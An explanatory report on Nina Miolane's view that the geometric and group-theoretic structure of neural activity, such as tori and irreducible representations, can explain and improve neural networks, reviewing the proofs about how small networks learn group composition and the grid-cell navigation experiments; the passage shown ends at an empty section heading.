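# Nina Miolane's view that geometric and algebraic structure can make neural networks interpretable

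## Who Nina Miolane is and what she claims

Nina Miolane is a mathematician and machine learning researcher who studies how brains and artificial neural networks represent information. She has degrees in mathematics and physics from École Polytechnique and Imperial College London, and she worked at start-ups before joining UC Santa Barbara in 2021. She directs the Geometric Intelligence Lab there and said in September 2025 that it had 14 researchers.

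Roughly, Miolane thinks that when a network handles a task well, the joint activity of its neurons tends to take mathematical forms such as rings, doughnut-shaped surfaces and sets of symmetries, and that equations can explain why. She thinks those equations would help people understand artificial networks and build better ones. She has no single manifesto, so a reader has to piece the view together from her lab's web page, a public talk and papers she wrote with others.

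An artificial neural network is a large collection of simple units, called neurons, each of which takes in numbers, weights them and passes a number on. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are right. Nobody writes down the resulting procedure, so the people who built the network can read every number inside it and still not know how it reaches its answers. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to reverse-engineer trained networks to find which properties of the input they represent and which algorithms they run. Researchers call such a property, for example "pink" or "elephant", a feature. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes a common strategy in the field of picking a simplified task where one can follow the computation down to the weights and neurons.

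### From firing rates to shapes

In Long Now's *The Geometry of Consciousness* (2026), a public talk of 20 April 2026 with the science historian Claire Isabel Webb, Miolane starts from a puzzle in biology. A neuron either fires or does not, and its pulses are nearly all the same size, yet experience comes in degrees. Edgar Adrian, who won a Nobel Prize in 1932, hung weights from a muscle in a dead frog's leg and recorded from the neurons that respond to stretching. A heavier weight left the size of the pulses alone and made them more frequent. The number of pulses in a given time, the firing rate, can therefore carry a continuous quantity. (Most artificial neurons skip the pulses and output a number directly.)

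Miolane then takes three neurons whose firing rates rise and fall. She gives each neuron its own axis in a three-dimensional space, instead of the usual plot of three lines against time. If the neurons are firing 5, 12 and 3 times a second, their activity is represented by the point (5, 12, 3), which moves as the rates change. This list of all the neurons' activity levels at one moment is an activation vector. With 150 neurons, it is a point in a 150-dimensional space, which nobody can picture but where the same arithmetic applies.

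In her animation, a simulation, the moving point traces out the surface of a doughnut, which mathematicians call a torus. The textbook formula for a torus shows how three wavy lines can do this:

rate 1 = c + (R + r cos φ) cos θ

rate 2 = c + (R + r cos φ) sin θ

rate 3 = c + r sin φ

Here θ measures how far around the ring of the doughnut the point has gone, and φ how far around the tube. R and r set the sizes of the ring and the tube, and c is a constant large enough to keep the rates positive. The three rates depend only on the two angles, so the point always stays on the surface. Each angle returns to its starting point after a full turn, so the torus closes on itself in two independent directions. Miolane looks for similar low-dimensional structure in real recordings. She cites one from a mouse in which the activity of 150 neurons stayed on a two-dimensional torus, although it could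 in principle have varied across all 150 dimensions.

A torus is one example of a manifold. *Beyond Euclid* (Sanborn, Mathe and colleagues, 2024), a survey whose last author is Miolane, defines a manifold as a continuous space that looks flat close up, whatever its overall shape. The Earth's surface is a familiar example. A ring is a one-dimensional manifold, and in the talk Miolane says the neurons that track where an animal's head is pointing produce a ring, as one might expect, since a direction is an angle. The survey also distinguishes geometry, which deals with distances and angles, from topology, which deals with how a space is connected. The everyday word "shape" covers both. Stretching a torus changes its geometry, but it remains a torus.

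### Symmetries and groups

A symmetry is a transformation that leaves the essential properties of a thing unchanged. Sanborn and colleagues give the example of a storm's position on the globe. Moving the zero of longitude changes the storm's coordinates but not its location. A group is a set of reversible transformations that can be combined. Marchetti and colleagues give the exact conditions: combining any two members yields another member, the bracketing of a chain of combinations doesn't affect the result, one member does nothing, and every member has an inverse that undoes it.

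An equilateral triangle has six symmetries, three rotations (counting the one that does nothing) and three reflections. Rotating and then reflecting gives a different result from reflecting and then rotating, so order matters in this group. Order doesn't matter when moving the hour hand of a clock, since moving it forward 5 hours and then 9 leaves it 2 hours ahead of where it started, as does moving it 9 and then 5.

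A group can also be a manifold. The rotations of a circle form a group, and plotting each rotation as a point at its angle produces a ring. So "the activity lies on a ring" and "the network computes by rotating" may describe the same structure. Marchetti and colleagues cite several studies in which networks trained on clock-style addition learned to add by rotating around circles.

Marchetti and colleagues extend this idea beyond clocks and triangles, arguing that many of the tasks people train networks on are fundamentally computations over groups. The argument is strong for puzzles and navigation, since solving a Rubik's Cube means composing moves and tracking a body through space means composing displacements. It is weaker for language. They note that reordering words sometimes preserves meaning and sometimes does not. Reorderings do form a group, but that does not mean that understanding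 a sentence consists of composing them.

### Why she studies populations

For much of the last century, neuroscientists asked what each individual neuron responds to. Miolane calls this programme the single-neuron doctrine and credits it with the discovery of neurons in the visual cortex that fire in response to vertical bars, and of "place cells" that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. Researchers also found a neuron that fired whenever a patient saw a photograph or drawing of Jennifer Aniston, or her written name.

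She has two objections to relying on it. The human brain has about 80 billion neurons, too many to catalogue one at a time. Many also respond to several unrelated things, perhaps the colour red and curvy lines, so even a complete catalogue would be hard to read.

The objection from numbers loses some force for artificial networks, where researchers can record everything and automate the work. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, another paper with Miolane as last author, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) mention an automated analysis that scored the interpretability of more than 70 million units across 835 computer vision models. These scores don't explain what the units do, but the number of units is evidently a smaller obstacle there than in a brain. The objection from mixed responses applies fully to artificial networks, and it is probably the better reason for studying populations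 in AI.

Webb asked her how she persuades colleagues to stop hunting for single neurons. Miolane replied that she does not try to, because "both approaches have value" and hers depends on theirs. The periodic firing of grid cells, which fire in a repeating grid pattern as an animal crosses a room, produces the mouse torus. Researchers studying one neuron at a time had already found these cells. The Geometric Intelligence Lab makes a stronger claim on its page about brain research, writing that memory, perception and behaviour come from groups of neurons and not from single ones. Miolane's milder view fits the evidence better. Klindt and colleagues observe that population codes are common in motor control but less common in visual areas, and they leave the reason as an open question.

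### Kepler, Newton and the missing mathematics

On its front page, the Geometric Intelligence Lab now says that researchers struggle to understand the AI systems they build, which leaves those systems "hard to control and trust". The lab hypothesises that the field lacks the right mathematics. It proposes to develop that mathematics, use it for a theory of intelligence that covers brains and machines, and build it into new networks that perform better "without necessarily scaling data, parameters, or compute".

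This wording is recent. In April 2024 the Geometric Intelligence Lab introduced itself with the sentence "We reveal the geometric signatures of natural and artificial intelligence", and asked what the geometry of a deep learning model might be. It was still using that introduction well into 2025. By February 2026 the lab had put up the present statement, which changed the stated aim from revealing structure to supplying a missing theory and added the remark about control and trust. The new wording doesn't indicate a conversion, since Miolane had already written about mathematical rules that govern how brains and machines organise information in a CV she updated in September 2025. She had also been giving talks entitled "Geometric Intelligence in Minds and Machines" since at least February 2025.

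In the Long Now talk, she explained her lab's theoretical goal by comparing it to the history of physics. Kepler discovered that the planets move in ellipses, an exact geometric finding that left open why the orbits had that shape. Newton then derived the ellipses from his laws of motion and gravitation. In this comparison, reporting that neural activity forms a torus is like Kepler's discovery, and her lab wants to explain why the activity has that shape, as Newton did for the orbits.

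Miolane told the audience that a theory that only accounts for existing recordings is "just a good story". She compared it to a machine learning model, which developers fit to one set of data and then test on new data. Likewise, a theory of neural geometry should predict what shapes will appear in circuits nobody has examined, and experimenters should then test those predictions. She said her lab had such predictions for parts of the visual cortex and was about to check them with colleagues. By her standard, the theory had not yet faced its main test in the brain when she presented it in April 2026.

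### Three claims in one

Her view bundles together a descriptive, an explanatory and a practical claim, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

The descriptive claim is that networks contain this kind of structure. Anyone with the activation vectors can check it, at least for a given network and task. Miolane says the torus appears in artificial networks with different architectures and random starting points, in mice and rats, and "to some extent" in monkeys and humans.

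The explanatory claim is that equations show why the structure is there. Supporting this claim requires deriving the shape from the task and the learning process, not just finding it repeatedly. Preferably, the derivation would also give the conditions under which the shape would fail to appear.

Miolane claims that understanding geometric and algebraic structure in neural networks helps people in two ways, one of which is in designing networks. She told the Long Now audience that a network with billions of parameters learns geometric representations on its own, while a smaller one does worse until its designers build the geometry in. Sanborn and colleagues argue that built-in structure narrows the range of solutions that training has to search, so a model whose structure suits the problem should need fewer parameters. In her CV, Miolane reports accuracy gains of up to 66%, or equal accuracy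 from models ten times faster, on small, noisy or complex datasets. But Sanborn and colleagues concede that few papers in the area report parameter counts and that researchers rarely test two models on the same benchmark, which makes the general advantage hard to measure. Building a network to respect rotations also doesn't show whether ordinary networks learn to do so on their own.

The other half concerns understanding and trust, and its argument is much less developed. Neither the lab's front page nor the talk explains how an equation for a network's geometry would let anyone control the network. Klindt and colleagues come closest to explaining this. They cite AI's use in healthcare, finance and security as a reason for transparency, and argue that mathematical guarantees about how networks encode features would give interpretability a firmer basis.

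### How much of this is Miolane's own

Miolane states the ambition and the physics comparison in her own words, but the technical results are joint work. She is the last of five authors on *Sequential Group Composition*, where Marchetti and Kunin share first place. The method for that paper came from *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025), where she is the last of eight. She is also last on *Beyond Euclid* and on the paper by Klindt and colleagues about superposition, the overlaying of many features in shared neurons. In this field the last author is usually a senior researcher who guided the work, and the Geometric Intelligence Lab lists Klindt and Sanborn as former postdocs and Kunin as a former visiting student. It is therefore reasonable to treat the papers as part of her programme, but not to call the theorems hers or to assume that she would put every sentence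 the way her co-authors did.

The word "interpretable" appears in the title of the paper by Klindt and colleagues and throughout the text. Marchetti and colleagues name mechanistic interpretability as one of three fields they contribute to, alongside learning dynamics and the study of what different architectures can compute. In the talk, Miolane uses "interpretable" only in passing, when discussing single neurons that are hard to read. She prefers the phrase "a mathematical theory of intelligence", and she seems to see interpretability more as a benefit of having such a theory than as the reason for wanting one.

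Miolane has said very little about AI risk. The closest thing to a statement on AI safety is the remark about control and trust on the Geometric Intelligence Lab's page. Her Long Now conversation covers consciousness, regret and data centres' energy use, but not the danger of AI systems escaping human control. The lab describes her interview on the *Mind Over Matter* podcast, which her CV dates to 2024, as about geometric AI, natural intelligence and neurodegenerative disease. An essay she wrote alone, which *PLOS Biology* published in June 2025 and Long Now republished, comes a little closer to the subject. She compares AI to an overeager intern who might set the lab on fire, and says scientists must learn when to trust it and when to correct its course, but her concern is bad science from small and noisy datasets.

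## Mathematical proofs about how networks learn group structure

The best evidence for Miolane's explanatory claim comes from very small networks that learn to combine the elements of a group. Most of this work starts with modular addition, the clock arithmetic of the previous section. The network receives two whole numbers between 0 and p − 1 and must output their sum, which wraps round to 0 at p.

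### Irreps and Fourier features

Put the p numbers on a circle, with the number a at the angle 2πa/p, and addition becomes rotation. The numbers can also go round the circle several times. At frequency f, the number a sits at the angle 2πfa/p. A network that holds the cosines and sines of these angles can add by using the identity

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

The right-hand side multiplies a quantity from the first number by a quantity from the second. Weighted sums alone can't compute this product, but a neuron that squares its input can, because (u + v)² contains the term 2uv.

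Each frequency gives an irreducible representation, or irrep, of the clock group. An irrep assigns a matrix to every element of a group so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements, and it can't be split into sets of smaller matrices that also do this. For a clock, each matrix is a single complex number that encodes an angle. Groups in which the order of combining elements matters have at least one irrep with larger matrices.

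The six symmetries of an equilateral triangle, which form the group D3, have three irreps. The trivial irrep assigns 1 to every symmetry. The sign irrep assigns 1 to rotations and −1 to reflections, which fits because two reflections make a rotation and −1 × −1 = 1. The two-dimensional irrep assigns to each symmetry the 2×2 matrix that moves the triangle's corners in the same way.

A Fourier transform over a group splits a list of numbers, one per group element, into one component for each irrep. If x is the list, its component at the irrep ρ is

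x̂[ρ] = sum over all elements g of ρ(g)† x[g]

where † means transposing the matrix and taking complex conjugates. On a clock this is the ordinary discrete Fourier transform, which engineers use to split a sound into frequencies. The components are Fourier features.

Researchers found these features in trained networks before anyone could derive them. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda and colleagues, 2023) reverse-engineered small transformers, and Kunin and colleagues credit it with finding that such networks add by rotating. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda then described an algorithm that uses irreps to compose the elements of any finite group, in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023). They concluded from the weights and outputs of trained networks that the networks had learned this algorithm, and checked this by disabling parts of the networks. All the networks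 learned circuits from the same family, but which ones each network learned, and in what order, looked arbitrary.

### Dormant and active neurons

Kunin and colleagues say that mechanistic interpretability lacks a theory that predicts when and how a feature will emerge. Their method, Alternating Gradient Flows (AGF), starts from the equations of training. It applies to networks that have one layer of neurons between input and output and whose weights all start very close to zero.

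At the start every neuron is dormant, meaning that its weights are too small to affect the output noticeably. Training nevertheless turns those weights towards the direction with the highest utility, which is the average over all inputs of

(the neuron's output) · (the error that remains)

When weights are near zero, they change direction much faster than they grow. A neuron therefore aligns with a feature while still too small to disturb the others, and the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) barely moves. Eventually one neuron reaches a threshold size and becomes active. The active neurons then adjust together until they can reduce the loss no further, and the dormant neurons turn towards whatever is now most useful for reducing the remaining error. This produces a loss curve shaped like a staircase, and AGF gives the order, timing and size of its drops.

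For modular addition, Kunin and colleagues encode the number *a* by taking a fixed list of *p* numbers and shifting it *a* places. They prove that the weights of a neuron with maximal utility are cosine waves at the strongest frequency in that list. Six or more such neurons can learn this frequency completely. The utility of the remaining neurons then has the same form as before, but without that frequency, so the network learns frequencies from strongest to weakest. In one experiment they took *p* = 20 and built the list from three waves with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. A network of 18 neurons learned the waves in that order, and its training closely followed the AGF curve.

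This also explains why the activations form a ring. Neurons with the same frequency but different phases have responses to an input that are shifted copies of a cosine, so their activation vectors trace a closed loop as the input number cycles through its values.

AGF is an approximation. Kunin and colleagues prove that it converges to the true course of training as the starting weights shrink to zero, but only for diagonal linear networks, a much simpler model in which each input has its own pair of weights. For modular addition, the evidence that AGF tracks real training is that its curves closely match those from real training. The researchers also assume that a whole group of neurons activates at once, to simplify the mathematics.

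### Which irrep comes next

Marchetti and colleagues extend the method to any finite group and to sequences of any length. The network receives k encoded elements and must output the encoding of their product, in order. They prove that no linear network can do this. For a two-layer network, they prove that the neurons with maximal utility align with a single irrep (together with its complex conjugate), namely the one with the highest score among those the network has not yet learned:

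score(ρ) = ‖x̂[ρ]‖^(k+1) / (C n)^((k−1)/2)

Here ‖x̂[ρ]‖ is the largest factor by which the encoding's component at ρ can stretch a vector, n is the dimension of the irrep, and C is 1 if the irrep is real and 2 otherwise. The score rises with the strength of the component. It falls as the dimension grows because the utility multiplies together k + 1 sets of weights. With a fixed total amount of weight, each set contributes less when the irrep is larger, and this reduction compounds as the sequence gets longer.

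In the triangle group, for example, each element can be one-hot encoded as a list of six numbers with a single 1. If the mean is then subtracted, both non-trivial irreps have strength 1, so their scores differ only because their dimensions do. The sign irrep scores 1 for any number of inputs, while the two-dimensional irrep scores 1/√2, or about 0.71, for two inputs and 0.25 for five.

Marchetti and colleagues trained networks on this case for k = 2 to 5. The networks learned the sign irrep first, and the delay before they learned the two-dimensional one grew with k. This fits the formula, but the researchers also changed the scale of the starting weights with k, so the growing delay can't be attributed to the bias alone. They argue that Chughtai and colleagues had trouble seeing any order because their networks combined only two elements, and the bias has a small effect in that case.

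The clean staircases in Marchetti and colleagues' other experiments depend partly on the choice of encoding. They report that irreps of similar strength tend to emerge together, so they spaced the strengths out, and they got clearer steps when the low-dimensional irreps were much stronger. An encoding without this tuning may not produce a visible staircase.

### Width and depth

To compose k elements in one step, a two-layer network has to multiply k quantities together. For two quantities, a pair of squaring neurons is enough:

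z₁z₂ = ¼[(z₁ + z₂)² − (z₁ − z₂)²]

For k quantities, with neurons that raise their input to the power k, this trick takes 2^(k−1) neurons, one for each pattern of plus and minus signs (a pattern and its exact reverse count once). Marchetti and colleagues then show that a clock group with |G| elements needs no more than

(k + 1) × 2^(k−1) × ⌊|G|/2⌋

neurons in total. The last factor, |G|/2 rounded down, counts the frequencies, and the factor k + 1 comes from extra copies that cancel unwanted terms. For a clock with ten hours, the formula gives 30 neurons for two inputs, 480 for five and 28,160 for ten.

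The proof shows only that this number is sufficient, although one of the paper's captions calls it a lower bound. Marchetti and colleagues do show that the exponential growth is necessary. They cite a theorem that writing a product of k variables as a sum of kth powers takes at least 2^(k−1) of them, so a network of this kind needs a factor of that order. A more efficient construction might still reduce the other two factors.

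They compared the formula with 2,205 training runs on clock groups, covering 21 group sizes from 2 to 22, 21 widths from 18 to 378 neurons, and sequence lengths from 2 to 6. The width that networks needed grew roughly as the formula predicts. Somewhat narrower networks often did well with partial solutions, but their training tended to be unstable. The runs provide the least evidence about long sequences, because for sequences of length 6 the formula requires 448 neurons once the group has four elements, which is more than the widest network had.

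Deeper networks can avoid the explosion in width because bracketing doesn't change a product in a group. Marchetti and colleagues construct a recurrent network that takes in one element at a time and keeps a running product. It needs k steps for k elements, but its width doesn't grow with k. They also construct a feedforward network that multiplies neighbouring pairs in parallel, then pairs of the results, and so on, so eight elements take three rounds. Both networks keep the irreps separate throughout.

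These proofs show that good solutions exist, but training might not find them. The only evidence that it does comes from recurrent networks that Marchetti and colleagues trained on pairs of clock numbers. Those networks learned irreps one at a time, and the matrix that carries information between steps nearly split into a separate block for each irrep, as in the construction. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, may have further shortcuts for some groups, and Marchetti and colleagues leave open when training would favour them.

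### Irreps or cosets

Researchers can inspect a trained network and reach two incompatible explanations of it. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the setup of Chughtai and colleagues for the permutations of five and six items. They concluded that the networks used a different algorithm from the one Chughtai and colleagues had proposed, based on cosets. A coset is a shifted copy of a subgroup, such as the set of all orderings of five items that put item 2 in position 4.

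There are 25 sets of this kind, and knowing which of them contain the answer is enough to identify it. Stander and colleagues found neurons that test for membership. Each of the two permutations contributes one of five values, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, and the contributions cancel exactly when the product lies in the coset. Almost every neuron they examined took only a few distinct values, which matched the cosets of some subgroup. They concluded that it is very hard to be confident of an interpretation, even in a setting this simple.

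Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, largely reconciled the two accounts. Each neuron uses a single irrep, as Chughtai and colleagues thought, but the irrep's matrices also permute a small set of learned vectors. For permutations of five items, these can be five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. A neuron's response to one input depends only on where the input's matrix sends one of these vectors, so it can take at most five values, one per coset.

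Wu and colleagues also tested their explanation rigorously by turning it into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy for a network from its weights. The program ran three times faster than trying every input, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of their networks on permutations of five items. The guarantee was below 95% for the other networks, so the reconciliation is probably incomplete. The earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee.

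A proof about training can remove some of this ambiguity by deriving the final weights. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives such a proof for two inputs and any finite group. With probability one over the random starting weights, every neuron ends up with a single irrep and its complex conjugate. Within that irrep, the neuron's matrix of Fourier coefficients shrinks to rank one, meaning one column multiplied by one row. The paper doesn't address cosets, but Marchetti and colleagues, whose own construction uses rank-one matrices, regard the rank-one property as essentially equivalent to the shuffled vectors of Wu and colleagues.

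For groups in which order doesn't matter and whose only real irrep is the trivial one, He and colleagues also explain how the neurons jointly produce the answer. The neurons spread evenly over irreps and phases, and most of their individual errors cancel. This leaves a score of 2 for the right answer and 1 for each input combined with itself, on top of a constant. On a 15-hour clock, the scores for 4 + 9 have their main peak at 13 and smaller false peaks at 8 and 3. Further training scales up the scores until the main peak dominates. For groups in which order matters, they rely on experiments to show that the network gets the right answers. Their network reached perfect accuracy on a 21-element group of this kind.

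This is valuable support for the explanatory claim because it comes from a separate team at Yale that used a different loss and didn't rely on AGF. It also complicates the idea that networks are biased towards small irreps. He and colleagues derive the same penalty for dimension at k = 2, yet in their experiments higher-dimensional irreps ended up with more of the neurons. Random starting weights have larger components in those irreps, and training amplifies this initial advantage. One result concerns the order in which irreps appear, and the other concerns the share of neurons each one gets. He and colleagues also hold the size of each neuron's weights fixed while it specializes in an irrep, so no neuron can activate before the others. Still, it would be too broad to summarize either paper as showing that networks are biased towards simple irreps.

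### How far the proofs reach

Marchetti and colleagues acknowledge that they assume finite groups, encodings that the group itself generates, polynomial activation functions (the rule that turns a neuron's input into its output), mean squared error, training on all the data at once, and starting weights that shrink to zero. They also assume that neurons stay within their irrep after activating, which held approximately in their experiments, and more closely when the starting weights were smaller. They have no theory of how deep or recurrent networks learn.

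The proofs cover only finite groups, which leaves out the continuous rotations and movements that matter for navigation. They also assume that the network sees every possible input during training, so they can't explain why a network gets unseen cases right, a limitation that may matter more for AI. He and colleagues list generalisation to unseen cases as an open problem, including grokking, where a network first memorises its examples and only much later generalises.

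The derivation needs the activation function's expansion around zero to include a term of degree k. The smooth functions tanh and GeLU lack this term at lengths k = 2 and k = 3 respectively, and in those cases networks seemed to learn several irreps at about the same time. At lengths where the term was present, the same functions gave the usual sequence. A real explanation should identify conditions like this, under which the mechanism fails. But ReLU, which has no such expansion because of its corner at zero, also behaved much like the polynomial case, so the derivation can't be a complete explanation.

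Fourier features also appear outside these toy networks. Marchetti and colleagues cite several studies that found them in large language models doing arithmetic, but no one has extended the proofs to such models.

### Building the symmetry in

The same mathematics is useful to a designer who already knows which symmetry a task has. Suppose a network should ignore how far someone has shifted a signal around a circle. A shift by the angle φ changes the phase of the Fourier component F_k by kφ. The bispectrum combines components in threes so that these changes cancel:

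F₁ × F_k × (complex conjugate of F_(k+1)), where the phase changes are φ + kφ − (k + 1)φ = 0

The products don't change when the signal is shifted, but they preserve its shape. A full bispectrum has one product for every pair of frequencies, or n² for a signal of length n. In *The Selective G-Bispectrum and its Inversion*, Mataigne and colleagues (2024) give an algorithm for clock groups that needs only n products, which is 100 instead of 10,000 for a signal of length 100. The algorithm finds F₀ and the size of F₁, then uses each component to work out the next until it has recovered the signal up to an unknown shift. It divides by the components, so they mustn't be zero.

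A designer can get exact invariance with little computation, and without discarding anything else about the signal, if the designer knows the symmetry in advance and it is irrelevant to the task. The invariance comes from the designer's formula and would hold even before training, so it isn't evidence about what ordinary networks learn.

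## Experiments on navigation in brains and trained networks

The proofs about finite groups do not cover navigation, but it is the example Miolane uses most in public. She argues that grid cells and artificial networks trained to track position develop the same torus-shaped pattern of activity because both run the same algorithm.

### The torus in rats

The recording she describes matches one reported by Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022) in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, although the animals were rats, not mice. They recorded 7,671 neurons from three rats, in and around the medial entorhinal cortex, a brain region that helps track position. Each grid cell has a repeating hexagonal pattern. Grid cells belong to modules, and the patterns within a module have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted by different amounts. The researchers found six modules,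 and their best-known picture comes from 149 cells in one of them.

To draw the picture, they compressed the 149 firing rates to six dimensions and then to three. Compression can distort a shape, so they also counted holes in the six-dimensional version using persistent cohomology, which places a ball around every data point and grows the balls until they merge. Accidental holes close quickly as the balls grow, so they looked for holes that lasted. A torus has one connected piece, two independent loops and one enclosed cavity. All six modules had these features, which lasted longer than any in 1,000 shuffled copies of the data.

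The torus also survived changes that disturbed the firing patterns of individual cells. On a raised track shaped like a wagon wheel, the hexagons became irregular, but the torus remained and cells kept their places on it. During sleep, it appeared in five of the six modules in REM sleep and four in slow-wave sleep. The module without it in either stage had only 72 usable cells, perhaps too few to reveal it. Hermansen, Klindt and Dunn also found the torus in mice running on a wheel with their heads fixed (*Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior*). The descriptive claim is therefore well supported for rodent grid cells.

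### Why repeating maps give a torus

A standard idealisation, which *Hexagons all the way down* uses, treats a grid cell's map as the sum of three plane waves, like three sets of ripples crossing at 60 degrees. Let α and β be the phases of two of the waves at the animal's position. The directions of the waves fix the third phase as α + β, so the firing rate of cell i is

rate = c + cos(α − aᵢ) + cos(β − bᵢ) + cos(α + β − aᵢ − bᵢ)

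The constants aᵢ and bᵢ give the shift of that cell's pattern, and c keeps the rate positive. Every cell in the module has the same α and β, so two angles determine all 149 rates, just as two angles determine the three coordinates of a point in the textbook formula for a torus. The formula contains six varying quantities, the cosine and sine of α, β and α + β. This fits Gardner and colleagues' finding that six components captured a particularly large share of the variation.

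One can also picture the floor as identical diamond-shaped tiles. Leaving a tile on one side is the same as entering it on the opposite side, so gluing opposite sides together gives a torus. The activity of a single module doesn't indicate which tile the animal is in, but modules with different spacings can together narrow it down.

This derivation uses smooth firing rates, but in recordings of real spikes, hexagonal maps are not enough for a torus to appear. *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology* (2025) reports that shifting recorded spikes by roughly 100 to 500 milliseconds destroyed the torus but hardly affected the hexagonal maps. The torus therefore also depends on the timing of the cells' activity, which the paper attributes to brain rhythms.

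### Is a Fourier code the best code?

Each of the three waves is a Fourier component of space. When the animal moves, the phases advance in proportion to the displacement. The brain could therefore perform path integration, which means tracking position from self-motion, by rotating angles, much as the networks in the previous section add clock numbers.

In the Long Now talk, Miolane argued that the maps repeat because this encodes space efficiently. A sound engineer can keep only the few strongest frequencies of a signal and still reproduce it well. Likewise, she said, brains and networks can represent space with a few Fourier components, compute with those and then decode the result. She called this the most efficient encoding her lab could think of.

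The argument depends on an assumption about which signal the network must reproduce. A few frequencies approximate a signal well only if they carry most of it, and a narrow bump of activity at one location is spread over many frequencies. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, review theories of this kind and find that some natural versions of efficient coding favour place cells over grid cells. Many models that combine efficiency with path integration produce shifted, aligned copies of one grid, but most produce only a single module. Multiple modules appear only when the objective is also nonlinear.

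The torus can be derived more directly from algebra. The order of displacements doesn't matter, so they form a commutative group. *The Principle of Isomorphism* (2025) also requires the neural states to form a connected, two-dimensional and compact space (roughly, one of finite extent with no missing edges). Only a torus meets all these conditions. An infinite plane, for example, isn't compact. This derivation doesn't give the hexagons. The algebraic approach predates the lab's work, since *On Path Integration of Grid Cells* (Gao, Xie and colleagues, 2021) had already identified a group-representation condition that path integration must satisfy.

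Miolane said in April 2026 that her lab was about to publish its own explanation. Kunin, Kymn and colleagues (2026), with Miolane as last author, probably outline it in the conference abstract *A group theoretic perspective on path integration and the emergence of grid cells*. In May 2026 the website of her doctoral student Francisco Acosta still listed the full paper as in preparation.

According to the abstract, the team proved that a simple recurrent network also learns irreps one at a time, in order of how much each contributes to the target. For movements in a plane, the irreps are the Fourier waves needed to form hexagonal patterns. Neurons abruptly specialise in one irrep and form separate modules, with their phases spread evenly. This is a stronger kind of explanation than the efficiency argument because it describes how training finds the code. But a single wave produces stripes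 and a hexagonal map needs three, so the team will have to explain in the full paper what combines them. The proof is also for finite groups, so it would apply to a room only if the room were treated as a finite set of positions that wraps around.

### Do trained networks reliably find it?

A typical navigation network receives the speed and direction of a simulated animal at each step. It updates its activity r from the previous activity and this input u:

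r(t + 1) = σ(W r(t) + U u(t))

Here W and U are learned weights and σ is the activation function. A readout layer turns r into the activity of simulated place cells. The designers choose the target pattern for those cells, and this choice is central to a long dispute.

In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (2023), Sorscher, Mel and colleagues found that such networks develop hexagonal grid cells when firing rates can't go below zero. Their theory explains why the pattern is hexagonal, and the trained networks fitted neural recordings significantly better than hand-designed models did. This is consistent with Miolane's claim that the torus appears "across initialization and architecture".

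Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022). Their networks almost always learned to track position, but almost never developed grid-like units unless the designers chose and tuned the readout targets to produce them. Schaeffer and colleagues report that even then, the units lacked key properties of biological grid cells. Fiete told the McGovern Institute, for its article *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022), that networks with looser requirements on the readout usually don't develop such units, "even though they still solve the path integration task".

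Sorscher and colleagues argued in a 2022 reply that the failures came partly from design choices that were never part of their theory. Schaeffer, Fiete and others answered in 2023 with a paper on the theory's assumptions.

The two sides disagree less about the mathematics than about what it implies. In the usual setup, each target place cell has a central bump of activity surrounded by a dip. A plain bump is strongest at the lowest spatial frequencies, but one with a surrounding dip can be strongest at a particular higher frequency, which the network then learns. Kunin, Kymn and colleagues similarly write in their abstract that the order in which irreps emerge depends on the target. If their theory is right, networks that can navigate won't necessarily all learn the same Fourier code.

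The lab's own networks don't resolve the question, because they were built with these same design choices. The researchers used the bump-and-dip targets in the two-agent study below. In the reward study, they used a model whose designers had divided the neurons into modules in advance and added a term to the training objective that makes distances in neural space change equally in every direction. Miolane is right about random starting points with this kind of setup, but her claim about architectures is too strong unless it means architectures with suitable targets and constraints. The task still plays a role, according to Dorrell and Whittington's review, because path integration is one of the ingredients that produce properly aligned grids.

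### Adding a reward

In the talk, Miolane said that when her lab placed a reward in a network's environment, the network devoted more neurons to that location and the torus deformed to represent it at better resolution. She added that neuroscientists see the same in animals. The experiment published by Acosta, Dinc and colleagues in *Global Distortions from Local Rewards* (2024) differs from her account.

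The team started with a trained network of 1,800 neurons, over 70% of which counted as grid cells. They then trained it further with a heavier penalty for errors near the centre of the room, where the reward was. They did 667 runs across different conditions and settings.

The extra training consistently destroyed the torus when they let all the weights change, but the torus survived when they froze the readout to the place cells. They suggest that freezing the readout protects the existing map while the network learns about the reward. Whether the torus survives therefore depends on a choice by the experimenters, and nobody has shown that brains impose a similar restriction.

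The deformation also differed from the local one Miolane described, because firing patterns changed across the whole room. Some neurons developed rings of activity, some developed stripes, and others became active almost everywhere. Acosta and colleagues had expected the firing spots to move towards the reward, as earlier rodent experiments suggested, which would have magnified that part of the torus. To their "initial surprise", this didn't happen in any of their experiments. They concluded that local magnification is too simple an account of the effect of reward. They didn't analyse animal recordings, so their result challenges the usual reading of the rodent data without refuting it.

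They did correctly predict one geometric change. Suppose a firing spot is a Gaussian bump of width s, and the reward blurs it with another Gaussian of width b. The total activity stays the same, but the peak falls by the factor

s² / (s² + b²)

If b equals s, the peak halves. Lower peaks make the torus smaller without opening or closing any holes, and a module with many blurred neurons did shrink this way. A second prediction, that a module of only striped neurons would collapse from a torus to a circle, is less secure because the published supplement has a "TODO" note where part of the proof should be.

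The researchers judged the shrinkage, a change in size, from projections of the data. Acosta and others had published a method in 2023 for measuring the curvature of neural manifolds, but the reward paper reports no curvature measurements for the trained networks.

### Adding a second agent

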